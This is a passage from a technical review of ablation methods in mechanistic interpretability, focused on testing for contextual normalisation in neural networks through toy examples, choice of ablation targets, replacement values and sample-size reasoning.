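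Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and so tend to add fixed amounts to the logits. They qualify this with "up to layer norm", and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) similarly assumes that no normalisation layer acts on the outputs. For contextual normalisation, the effect of layer norm matters more than this additivity, because a component that increases the scale of the stream shrinks every logit by the same factor. If the logit differences are 2 and 1 in two contexts and an ablation halves both, the gap between the contexts falls from 1 to 0.5, which is the same error as in the toy network.

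The right comparison depends on the hypothesis. If the context is supposed to add evidence for one answer, the experimenter should subtract one logit difference from the other. If it is supposed to shrink the logits, the experimenter should take the logarithm of the ratio of the two differences, as long as both are positive. In either case, the experimenter should also check the individual logits, because indiscriminate damage can raise a logit difference by weakening a confident wrong answer.

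### Fitting a curve before and after

When neither a ratio nor a difference is constant, the experimenter can fit a normalisation formula to the whole sweep in both states and compare the parameters. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, describe a trainable network that suggests which parameters to include. In its simplest version, the steady response to a positive drive is

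yᵢ = (b zᵢ)² / (b₀² σ² + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (b zⱼ)²)

The weights w determine how much each neuron contributes to the pool, σ is the constant, and b₀ is the gain on the constant. The input gain b multiplies the drives in both the numerator and the pool, whereas G in the toy network acts only on the output. Giving the toy network an input gain as well shows why this matters:

| Change to the toy network | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | Context effect, c = 1 against c = 3 |
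|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Output gain halved | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Pool weight halved | 4 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| Input gain halved | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.51 |

Weakening the input reduces the context effect exactly as much as weakening the pool, so a fall in the log ratio does not prove that the ablated component belongs to the pool. The response without any context distinguishes the two cases, because only weakening the input lowers it. However, halving the output gain and the pool weight together produces the same full curve as halving the input gain, and only a recording of the pool's own activity could distinguish them.

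This ambiguity arose when Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues removed the feedback from their main network. The median suppression index fell from 51.6 to 19.8, but the response to stimuli confined to the receptive field also fell, so part of the lost suppression could reflect a weaker input. Refitting the curves with one parameter at a time held equal with and without feedback, as in the V1 cooling study, would help to settle this. Nobody seems to have compared fitted parameters before and after ablation in artificial networks. The comparison needs many more context levels than parameters.

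### Floors, ceilings and sample size

Accuracy is a poor outcome measure for these tests because it changes only when an output crosses a threshold. Suppose the toy network counts as correct whenever its output exceeds 0.9. The intact network is correct in both contexts, but halving G makes it wrong in the second only, so accuracy shows an interaction that does not exist. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures when searching for components, because many components usually contribute and few of them push the output across a threshold alone.

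A continuous measure can still have floor and ceiling effects. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* notes that a rise in probability from 0.85 to 0.95 is a larger change than one from 0.55 to 0.65. In log odds, it is nearly three times as large. When an answer's probability is already near zero, lowering its logit barely changes that probability. An audit of the language model GPT-2, described in a later section, ran into both problems. A pilot on the intact network can identify target strengths at which the response has room to rise or fall in every context.

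The number of inputs needed depends on how much the interaction varies between targets. A network without random elements always gives the same output for the same input, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs. The experimenter should calculate I for each target and then average. If I has a standard deviation of s across n targets, the 95 per cent margin of error for the average is about 2s/√n. With s = 0.3, a margin of 0.05 requires roughly 140 targets. Testing a target in more contexts makes its value of I more precise but does not increase n.

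Studdiford and Lupyan used 433 prompts with six variants each, which would make 2,598 pairs, but they report 2,730. Closely matched inputs can show an effect more clearly than a larger but more varied set. Ye and colleagues drew their test videos from 40 clips of a single moving square. They ablated 10 random selections of units for each of 10 video samples and found clear differences between the two kinds of unit. With 41 natural videos, the effects were smaller, and the clips varied too much for a precise estimate once the researchers had matched the units for responsiveness.

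Random seeds determine which components go into a random control ablation, and Studdiford and Lupyan averaged five such draws for each number of heads. Separate seeds determine a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. A claim about one particular network needs no further training seeds, but a claim about a design needs several separately trained networks, with the network as the unit of analysis. Testing more inputs does not make up for training too few networks. If I has a standard deviation of s across networks, the 95 per cent margin for its mean is about 2.5s with three networks, 1.2s with five and 0.7s with ten.

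## Choosing which part to remove

The interaction I shows whether an ablation changed the context effect, but a network has too many parts to remove one by one. Removing smaller parts gives more specific results but takes more computation. Ablation can also miss the mechanism entirely if the parts removed don't match how the network implements it. For example, if the normalisation pool lies along a direction spread across hundreds of neurons, removing those neurons one at a time may show almost no effect.

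### The possible targets

The table is for the smallest version of GPT-2. Each of its 12 layers has an attention block with 12 heads and a feedforward block with 3,072 neurons. The compute estimate assumes 140 targets in two contexts, or 280 forward passes per candidate.

| Target | What its removal can reveal | Candidates | Forward passes to test all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention or feedforward block | The depth at which the rescaling arises | 24 | 6,720 |
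| Attention head | Whether the effect needs what one head carries between tokens | 144 | 40,320 |
| Connection between two heads | The route by which the context reaches the pool | 9,504 | 2.7 million |
| Neuron | Whether a single unit contributes to the pool | 36,864 | 10.3 million |
| Direction or subspace | Whether a pattern across many neurons carries the pool | No limit | No complete sweep exists |

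Removing each block in turn is a sensible first step because it narrows the search to a few depths with little compute. The results are hard to interpret on their own because a block may feed both the drive and the pool. Removing a block also changes the norm of the residual stream, which alters the scale that every later normalisation layer applies.

Attention heads are likely candidates when the context lies in other tokens, because only heads carry information from one token to another. The experimenter has to remove a head's output before the block's output projection mixes it with the outputs of the other heads.

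Neurons are worth testing when information about the context and the target is already present at the same token. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to give individual neurons distinct functions. The architecture gives almost no special role to individual coordinates of the residual stream, so it is usually better to ablate a direction there. Experimenters cannot list every direction, so they need a hypothesis or an optimisation procedure to find candidates.

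Cutting a connection removes one component's influence on another and leaves its other influences intact. If a head supplies both the drive and the pool, removing it destroys the response, but cutting only its connection to the pool should abolish the context effect and preserve the response to the target alone. ACDC, a search procedure that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests connections one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. A search for contextual normalisation should use the change in I as its criterion instead.

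A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly, so the experimenter can also remove a step. Removing each step in turn shows when the context effect arises, and there are usually few enough steps to test them all.

### Removing one component at a time

In a sweep, the experimenter removes one candidate at a time, records the effect, and restores it before removing the next. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations to find which heads let a model use earlier text to predict later text.

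Olsson and colleagues chose induction heads as their candidates for ablation. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat". They identified these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Because they did not use ablation results to choose the heads, the ablations could have shown that the heads were unimportant.

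The outcome was the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for it, so this score is the logarithm of a ratio, like the context effect. If removing a head raises both losses equally, the score doesn't change. The comparison is less controlled than one with matched inputs because the 50th and 500th tokens are different words.

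In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced the benefit of earlier text. Olsson and colleagues claim strong causal evidence that these heads provide most of this benefit, but only for small transformers without feedforward blocks. Their evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

For the sweep, the team also had to separate a head's own contribution from its influence on other heads. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it, so removing the earlier head also disables the induction head. The team first ran the intact model and stored its attention patterns, which specify how strongly each token attends to every other. They then removed a head and ran the model again with the stored patterns in place. The induction head still attended to the right positions when the earlier head was removed,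 and the measured effect excluded anything that the removed head did by redirecting attention.

Replaying the stored attention patterns can hide contextual normalisation, because a component may normalise by drawing attention away from other tokens, and replaying keeps the attention weights at their old values. An experimenter should therefore run the sweep both with and without the stored patterns. If a component affects I only when the patterns can change, it acts through attention.

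Large sweeps also produce false positives. Suppose no head in GPT-2 affects the context effect on average, but I varies between targets with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 140 targets, the standard error for each head is 0.025. About seven of the 144 heads will then pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance, and the most extreme head will typically have an I of about 0.07 in either direction. Measuring the leading heads again on new targets removes most of this error and takes little compute because only a few heads remain.

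### Removing the top k together

A component may matter only in combination with others, and a cumulative ablation can detect this. The experimenter ranks the components, removes the first, then the first two, and so on, and plots the outcome against the number removed.

Studdiford and Lupyan used scores from their activation transplants to rank the heads of several language models in two ways, by sensitivity to a prompt's content and by sensitivity to its abstract structure. They then set the top k heads of each ranking to zero and measured how closely the model's answers tracked the accuracy of human participants on the same problems. In Gemma-4-12b, removing content-sensitive heads weakened this match even at small k. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing random heads did. When results were pooled over 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads again had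 the larger effect.

Depth may explain part of this difference. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones, and damage to an early layer passes through more of the network. Studdiford and Lupyan drew their random control heads from all the remaining heads, so the controls did not match the content-sensitive heads in depth. Drawing the controls from the same layers as the content-sensitive heads would remove this mismatch.

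Single and cumulative removals can lead to opposite conclusions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, review studies of class selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds more to one class of input than to the others. As in earlier work, Amjad and colleagues (2018) found no sign of a benefit from selectivity when they removed units individually, but their cumulative removals suggested that it helps. Redundancy between units could explain the discrepancy. A later section covers removing redundant parts together.

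A ranking by single effects does not account for how removing one head changes the effect of removing another. Two heads that do the same job may both rank near the top, or both near the bottom. The experimenter can instead remeasure all the remaining heads after each removal and take out whichever now has the largest effect. Removing ten of GPT-2's heads this way takes 1,395 tests, or about 390,000 forward passes with the same 280 inputs, compared with 144 tests for a fixed ranking. Even this search can miss a pair of heads if removing either one alone has no effect.

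As k grows, a cumulative ablation for normalisation will eventually remove the drive as well as the pool. The experimenter should therefore plot the responses alongside I and end the curve where the responses fall below the minimum chosen beforehand.

### Shortlisting with a cheap score

When ablating every component would take too much compute, researchers can calculate a quick score for each one and ablate only those with the highest scores. This works only if the score predicts the effect of ablation.

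Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested one such score in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number for the quality of an answer, which developers use to train other models. The last step multiplies the final residual stream h by a fixed vector w and adds a constant b. Since the stream is the sum of what all the blocks have added to it, the score splits into one term per block:

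score = w·h₀ + Σᵢ w·aᵢ + b

Here h₀ is the initial embedding of the text, aᵢ is the output of block i, and w·aᵢ is that block's linear attribution. Nadaf computed these attributions for pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and compared them with the effects of replacing a block's activations on the preferred answer with those on the other answer. Attribution took about 10 seconds per pair. Replacing all 64 blocks in turn took about 30 minutes per pair, so 140 pairs would take 70 hours on one graphics processor.

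Blocks with larger attributions did not tend to have larger replacement effects. Across the 64 blocks, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. On the Skywork pair for helpfulness, the last three feedforward blocks had the highest attributions (5.60 for the last), yet replacing them had almost no effect, while replacing the first feedforward block changed the score by 30.31. Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths compensate for the loss of a late block, whereas no later part can make up for the loss of an early one.

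These correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125 and come from only six comparisons, one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model. The methods also covered different tokens, because attribution used only the last token's stream, while the intervention replaced activations at every token. On helpfulness, the two answers in a pair differed by an average of only 6.4 points in Skywork, so a change of 30 points probably reflects a disrupted model more than a missing preference. The study gives good reason not to treat attribution as a substitute for ablation, but it is weak evidence about how often the two disagree.

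Contextual normalisation gives a more basic reason to expect disagreement. The sum above leaves out the normalisation layer between the residual stream and w, so linear attribution cannot detect a component that acts by changing the scale. In the earlier example, a component adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to a stream of length 3. If w has length 1 and points along the original stream, the component's attribution is zero, but the normalised output is 3/5 = 0.6 with the component and 1 without it.

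A gradient gives another cheap score. In attribution patching, the experimenter calculates how steeply the output changes with each activation, and multiplies this slope by the change that the ablation would make. One backward pass through the network supplies the slopes for all the components at once. The method would detect the component in the previous example, since the slope takes the normalisation layer into account. It can still badly underestimate a normaliser, because division is not linear. In the toy network R = G x / (1 + P), the slope with respect to the pool is

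dR/dP = −G x / (1 + P)²

The estimated effect of removing the pool is therefore G x P / (1 + P)², while the true effect is G x P / (1 + P). The estimate is too small by a factor of 1 + P, so the error is largest where normalisation is strongest. With x = 4 and P = 3, removing the pool raises the output by 3, but the gradient estimate is only 0.75. Removing the drive lowers the output by 1, which matches the gradient estimate exactly. A shortlist based on gradients would therefore rank the drive above the pool, even though removing the pool has three times the effect. Averaging the slope over several values of P between 3 and 0 corrects the error but requires a few more runs.

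Ablating a random sample of low-scoring components is a useful check on any score. If none of 20 sampled components affects I, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 14 per cent of the low-scoring components do.

### Selectivity as a guide

Neuroscientists have long chosen neurons to study by their selectivity, and many researchers do the same in artificial networks. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether image classifiers need class-selective units at all. They used the index

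SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's average response to the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average response to the others. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of the units.

Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity in a CIFAR10 classifier by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 per cent. Reducing selectivity in a second network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also found that training had not moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

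This experiment used retraining instead of ablation, so it does not show whether an ordinary network uses its selective units. Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablation cannot answer their question, because it removes a unit from a network that has learned to rely on it. But an experimenter who wants to know how one particular network normalises needs to measure that reliance.

Class selectivity is a particularly poor guide for finding a normalisation pool. A unit that adds up the activity of all its neighbours responds to every class and has a selectivity index near zero, so a search that starts with the most selective units would reach it last. Ranking candidates by their sensitivity to the strength of the context works better, although the units that receive the normalised signal are also sensitive to it.

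### Single neurons or directions

Suppose one neuron carries x + P and another carries x − P, and the next layer recovers the drive x from half their sum and the pool P from half their difference. With G = 1 and x = 4, the intact output is 2 when P = 1 and 1 when P = 3. Setting the second neuron to zero changes these outputs to 0.71 and 0.78, and setting the first to zero changes them to −3 and 1. Each removal damages both the drive and the pool, and neither result looks like a loss of normalisation. Removing the direction along which the two neurons differ gives 4 in both contexts, as expected from removing the pool.

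Whether trained networks are organised like this has been a matter of debate in work on recurrent networks. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained such networks on many cognitive tasks at once and compared how much each unit's activity varied in different tasks. For tasks A and B, the measure is the fractional task variance:

FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

The measure compares how much a unit's activity varies in two tasks, from −1 for a unit that varies only in task B to +1 for one that varies only in task A. In networks with the softplus activation function, which is never negative and grows without limit, the units formed clusters, and lesioning a whole cluster affected some tasks more than others. In networks with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, Yang and colleagues found no such clusters and concluded that these networks lacked a modular structure. Driscoll and colleagues (2024)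 proposed that such networks do have a functional structure, but that it is not aligned with single units.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this hypothesis in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks, with either softplus or tanh activations, and all reached more than 95 per cent accuracy. The main comparison was between two tasks that share no computation. In Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it reports the stronger of two stimuli.

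Saha and colleagues multiplied the activity h by a matrix Q and divided the result into a block for each task and a residual block for everything else. They allowed Q increasing freedom:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block consists of whole neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activity, so each block is a set of directions at right angles to one another.
- An invertible linear matrix can also stretch and shear the activity, within a limit, so the directions need not be at right angles.

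Each family contains the one before it. Training adjusted Q until a simple readout from each block could produce the correct output for its task. To ablate a block, the team transformed the activity with Q, set the block to zero and transformed the result back, at every time step. They scored the outcome with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

S₁ and S₂ are the losses of accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations should impair, and C₁ and C₂ are the losses on the tasks that they should spare. The index is the smaller S minus the larger C, so a good result from one ablation cannot make up for a poor result from the other. If S₁ and S₂ are 0.60 and 0.55, and C₁ and C₂ are 0.05 and 0.10, the index is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45.

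| Decomposition | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74 per cent of the units were specialised for one of the two tasks, and removing whole units was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh network, only 30 per cent were specialised, and removing them damaged the other task so much that the index was zero. Searching for a better assignment of units raised it only to 0.08. Removing the rotated and linear subspaces did separate the tasks, as Driscoll and colleagues had predicted. An experimenter who had removed only neurons from the tanh network would have wrongly concluded that the two tasks were inseparable.

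The gain depended on the tasks. When Saha and colleagues compared DM1 with a version that added a delay, or with one in which the network was cued to ignore a second set of stimuli, the index never exceeded 0.052. These tasks share most of their computation with DM1. A network's responses to one target in two contexts also share most of their computation, so it makes more sense to look for a subspace whose removal changes the context effect but spares the response to the target alone, and another whose removal does the reverse, than to look for one subspace per context.

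Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on the cued choice between motion and colour. Units and rotated subspaces both failed, but linear subspaces of 15 dimensions reached an index of 0.28, out of a practical maximum of about 0.37. The maximum is this low because the intact networks were right about 87 per cent of the time, and guessing between two options is right 50 per cent of the time.

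In these networks, a regression identified one axis that predicted the strength of the motion signal well (R² = 0.77) and another that did the same for colour (R² = 0.76). Removing either axis, or a third that predicted the cue almost perfectly, changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent. The axis that best predicts a variable may not contain all the activity that depends on that variable, which is why iterative nullspace projection removes one axis after another.

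In vision and language models, Saha and colleagues found separate subspaces for the content and style of images, and for the syntax and meaning of sentences. They tested each subspace by checking whether an item's nearest neighbours in it shared the property it was supposed to represent. This shows what information the subspaces contain, but not that the models use them separately.

### Testing a fitted subspace

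An optimisation that can choose among all directions may find one whose removal has the desired effect on the inputs used for fitting and on no others. The test inputs must therefore be new. Saha and colleagues measured their index on 500 held-out trials per task. They also ran two controls on the networks trained to choose between motion and colour:

| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the true targets | 0.261 |
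| Random, with the same amount of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Fitted to shuffled targets | 0.010 |

The freedom to stretch and shear was thus not enough to produce a dissociation.

Testing on held-out trials does not remove every bias. The linear values for Anti and DM1 match the highest that Saha and colleagues obtained across all the subspace sizes and limits on stretching they tried. The best result from many settings tends to overstate how well that setting works, unless separate data determined the choice. An experimenter can avoid this bias by splitting the targets into three sets: one to fit the subspace, one to choose its size, and one for a single final measurement. For contextual normalisation, the last set should also include context strengths that were not used for fitting.

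If a normalisation layer follows, maps more flexible than a rotation add a risk, because removing part of the activity can lengthen the activity vector. After a pure rotation, removal can only shorten the vector or leave its length unchanged, but this no longer holds when the directions are not at right angles. For example, take two directions 10 degrees apart and an activity vector of length 1 at right angles to the first. This vector is 5.76 steps along the second direction minus 5.67 steps along the first, so removing the first part leaves a vector of length 5.76. A later normalisation layer would then divide by a much larger scale, so the ablation itself would change the normalisation. It is therefore best to start with neurons, try rotated subspaces if neurons fail, and allow stretching only if rotation fails too. The results should include the length of the activity vector before and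 after each ablation.

### Removing recurrence

In a recurrent network, context may reach a unit only after several steps. *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction* gives an example from models that predict how neurons in macaque V1 and V2 respond to images. At each iteration, a unit receives input from the layer below and from units in the surrounding 3 × 3 neighbourhood. At the first iteration, the neighbours have no earlier activity to send, so the model works as a purely feedforward network.

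After training on large images shown for half a second, some models with seven iterations responded like V1 neurons. They showed surround suppression, and their responses to bars of increasing length rose and fell in the same way. Their responses also started strong and then settled at a lower level. The feedforward component of these models did not show some of these effects. That alone does not prove that surround suppression needs recurrence, because no feedforward network can produce a response that changes over time when shown a still image. Comparing suppression at the first iteration with suppression at later ones would settle the question. If suppression is absent at first and appears once the neighbours' signals arrive, the lateral connections are necessary for it.

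Comparing iterations also shows how far the pool extends. Each iteration lets signals travel one unit further, so distant parts of the surround can affect the response only at later iterations. The experimenter could fit the size curve at each iteration to test whether the pool widens with time. This would resemble the V1 cooling experiment, in which the loss of feedback narrowed the pool.

Reading the response at an early iteration changes the normalisation settings as well as the lateral input, because these models have a normalisation layer whose settings are trained separately for each iteration. A difference in scale cancels out of the log ratio, but a difference in offset does not. Setting the lateral weights to zero and running all seven iterations keeps the settings the same in the intact and ablated networks, although the ablated network then applies them to activity they were not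 trained for. If both methods gave the same result, the evidence would be stronger than from either alone.

The researchers also removed pathways by approximating the recurrent network as a set of feedforward paths of different lengths, deleting paths of one to three consecutive lengths, and retraining the rest. For small images shown briefly, deleting the shortest paths reduced prediction accuracy most. For large images shown for longer, slightly longer paths mattered more. This fits the idea that context takes extra steps to arrive, but because the networks were retrained and tested on prediction, it does not show which paths produce surround suppression in the original models.

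## Choosing what to put in its place

When an experimenter removes a component, the parts of the network that use its output still require a value in its place. The choice of value can make the same component look indispensable or irrelevant. If the component divides other signals, the choice also affects the size of those signals downstream.

### The replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the common methods in one notation. Let a(x) be the component's value on input x, and let M(x, a) be the network's output on x when the component has the value a. The intact network computes M(x, a(x)), and each method puts something else in the place of a(x):

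| Method | Replacement for a(x) | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What the network does if the component contributes nothing |
| Mean | The average of a(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′ | Whether it matters that the component varies between inputs |
| Resample | a(x′) for one other input x′ | Whether the output follows the component's value |
| Noise | a(x) + ε, where ε is random with mean zero | How precise the value has to be |
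| Optimal | The constant a* that gives the lowest loss | How well the network can do without any information from the component |

In a transformer, zero ablation of an attention head or feedforward block is the same as deleting it, because the component only adds its output to the residual stream. Mean ablation is the same as replacing the component with a fixed vector. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this equivalence to shrink models permanently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which repeats its zero-ablation tests with the mean, points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. For example, if a component's output is always near 50, setting it to 0 moves it about as far from its usual value as setting it to 100.

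In resample ablation, the other input can be chosen at random or matched to the original. For contextual normalisation, the useful match is the same target in a different context, so the ablation swaps one context for another.

Noise does not fully remove a component's information. Meng and colleagues (2022) used it to study how a language model recalls facts. In prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they added noise to the subject's token vectors, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token vectors. When Li and Janson repeated this in GPT-2-XL, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6 to 12.3 per cent. Replacing the subject with a constant lowered it to 8.7 per cent, even though they chose the constant to preserve the answer as well as possible. The noisy vectors evidently still carried some information about the subject.

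### Replacing the pool in the toy network

With the toy network's usual values, R = 4 / (1 + P), and P equals the context c. The table shows how the response changes when different values replace P. The last column is the squared change in the response, averaged over the two contexts.

| Replacement for P | R at c = 1 | R at c = 3 | Context effect | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
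| Zero | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Mean over both contexts (2) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Best constant (1.67) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Value from a random context (average response) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value from the other context | 1 | 2 | −0.69 | 1 |
| Mean within each context | 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |

Substituting any constant removes the context effect, because the denominator no longer depends on c, but the size of the response depends on which constant is used. Zero gives a response of 4 in both contexts, which is outside the intact range of 1 to 2, while the mean gives 1.33, which is within it.

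Swapping P between contexts gives the strongest evidence because it reverses the context effect. The interaction I, the intact context effect minus the ablated one, is 0.69 for each constant and 1.39 for the swap. Many kinds of damage can make two responses equal, for example by driving both to their maximum, but damage is much less likely to give each response the other context's value.

A reversal still doesn't prove that the component is the pool. Swapping the output R between contexts also gives 1 and 2, because R already contains the result of the division. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can take the replacement from a run in which the target is also stronger. For example, the network might be running on x = 4 at c = 1, with the replacement taken from a run on x = 8 at c = 3. The response then becomes 4/4 = 1 if the component is the pool, whatever the drive was in the other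 run, and 8/4 = 2 if it is the output. These values hold only when the drive does not enter its own pool. In the V1 formula it does, so the experimenter would have to calculate the expected response from the fitted formula.

The reference set used to compute a mean has to include inputs from every context. A mean taken within each context puts back the value that was already there, so the ablation appears to do nothing. This can happen by accident if the experimenter averages within batches and each batch contains only one context. Having unequal numbers of inputs from each context is less serious. If nine tenths of the reference inputs have c = 1, the mean is 1.2 and both responses are 1.82, so the effect of context still disappears, but the responses stay close to those of the more common context.

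If a component's output is a vector, the mean output can be much shorter than the individual outputs. For example, the mean of 100 vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, has a length of only 0.1. Replacing the output with such a short mean is nearly the same as deleting it, and disturbs the scale of later normalisation layers just as much. Resampling avoids this problem because the replacement is a vector that the component produces. Experimenters should therefore compare the length of the mean with the typical length of the component's output before relying on mean ablation.

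Adding noise does not remove the context effect. Adding either 0.5 or −0.5 to P with equal probability gives average responses of 2.13 and 1.02, which raises the effect slightly, to 0.74. The effect persists because the noisy pool still varies with the context, and it rises because the curvature of the division inflates the average more when the pool is small.

### Removing a divisor inflates what follows

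Deleting a component that divides a signal makes the signal larger, unlike deleting one that adds to it. With P set to zero, the toy network's responses double at c = 1 and quadruple at c = 3. Any later stage then receives larger inputs than it handled in training. If the network then fails at its task, the cause may be either the lost context or the larger responses.

Inflation can change the measured context effect even when the pool is intact. Suppose a later stage caps R at 3. Doubling the gain G raises the responses to 4 and 2, which the cap reduces to 3 and 2. The context effect then drops from 0.69 to 0.41.

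Two comparisons help separate inflation from lost context. In one, the experimenter replaces the pool with its mean instead of zero. If the later failure disappears, inflation caused it. In the other, the experimenter leaves the pool alone and raises the gain until the responses are about as large as they were after the ablation. The context is still available, so if the failure recurs, the size of the responses must have caused it. When a normalisation layer does the dividing, freezing its scale serves the same purpose.

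### The constant that does least damage

Li and Janson argue that a replacement can harm a network in two ways. It deletes what the component would have conveyed about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may then treat the input as a different one, or receive signals that contradict one another and respond in a way it never did in training. To measure a component's importance, they want to count the deletion and as little of the spoofing as possible. They therefore use the constant

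a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact network's output, and L measures how far the ablated output is from M(x). The loss gap is the average of L under an ablation.

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a smaller loss gap than optimal ablation. Let g(a) be the loss gap when the replacement is the constant a. The loss gap for zero or mean ablation is g at one particular value, and for random resampling it is the average of g over the values drawn. Neither can be lower than the minimum of g, which optimal ablation attains by definition. In the toy network with squared error as the loss, resampling draws P = 1 or P = 3, each with a loss gap of 0.5, while the minimum is 0.25. The proof does not cover swaps between matched inputs, where the replacement depends on the input.

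Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2's attention heads and feedforward blocks, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model had to complete with the correct name. For the median component, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under random resampling and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. They attribute the rest to spoofing, which would mean that most of the damage the older methods measured came from the replacement value rather than the missing information. They also ranked the components by loss gap and compared each ranking with one from a matched resampling, which replaced the names in the prompt with random other names. The ranking from optimal ablation was the closest, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590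 for zero ablation.

Researchers can't calculate the best constant, a*, directly in a large network, so they search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. It measures the loss on separate validation data every 50 steps and stops early if 150 steps bring no improvement. The result only approximates a*, but it is unlikely to be much worse than the mean because the search starts there.

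Optimal ablation can understate a component's role in contextual normalisation, because the loss gap can be small even when the context effect is gone. Suppose nine tenths of the inputs to the toy network have c = 1. The best constant is then about 1.11, which gives a response of 1.9 in both contexts. The average squared change in the response is only 0.09, so the pool looks unimportant even though the network has stopped normalising. The experimenter should therefore fit the constant on a balanced set of contexts and report I alongside the loss gap.

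An optimised constant may also hide a component's importance by eliciting a mechanism the network did not previously use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may do this, but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. The constant may also fail to remove all the spoofing, because no single value is neutral if a component always conveys something definite about the input.

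### Massive activations

The largest known disagreement between zero and mean ablation concerns a handful of activations in language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They roughly define an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. On a short sentence, at most four of the some 40,000 activations in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B meet this definition. The largest is around 2,000, and the median is 0.2. In this model, massive activations occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

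Sun and colleagues replaced these activations in the layer where they first appear, then measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) and accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Replacement | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
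| Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of average-sized activations to zero did no harm. Zero ablation therefore suggests that the massive activations are vital, while mean ablation suggests that they are irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the network needs these activations but their values hardly vary between inputs. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues conclude that the massive activations act as fixed biases.

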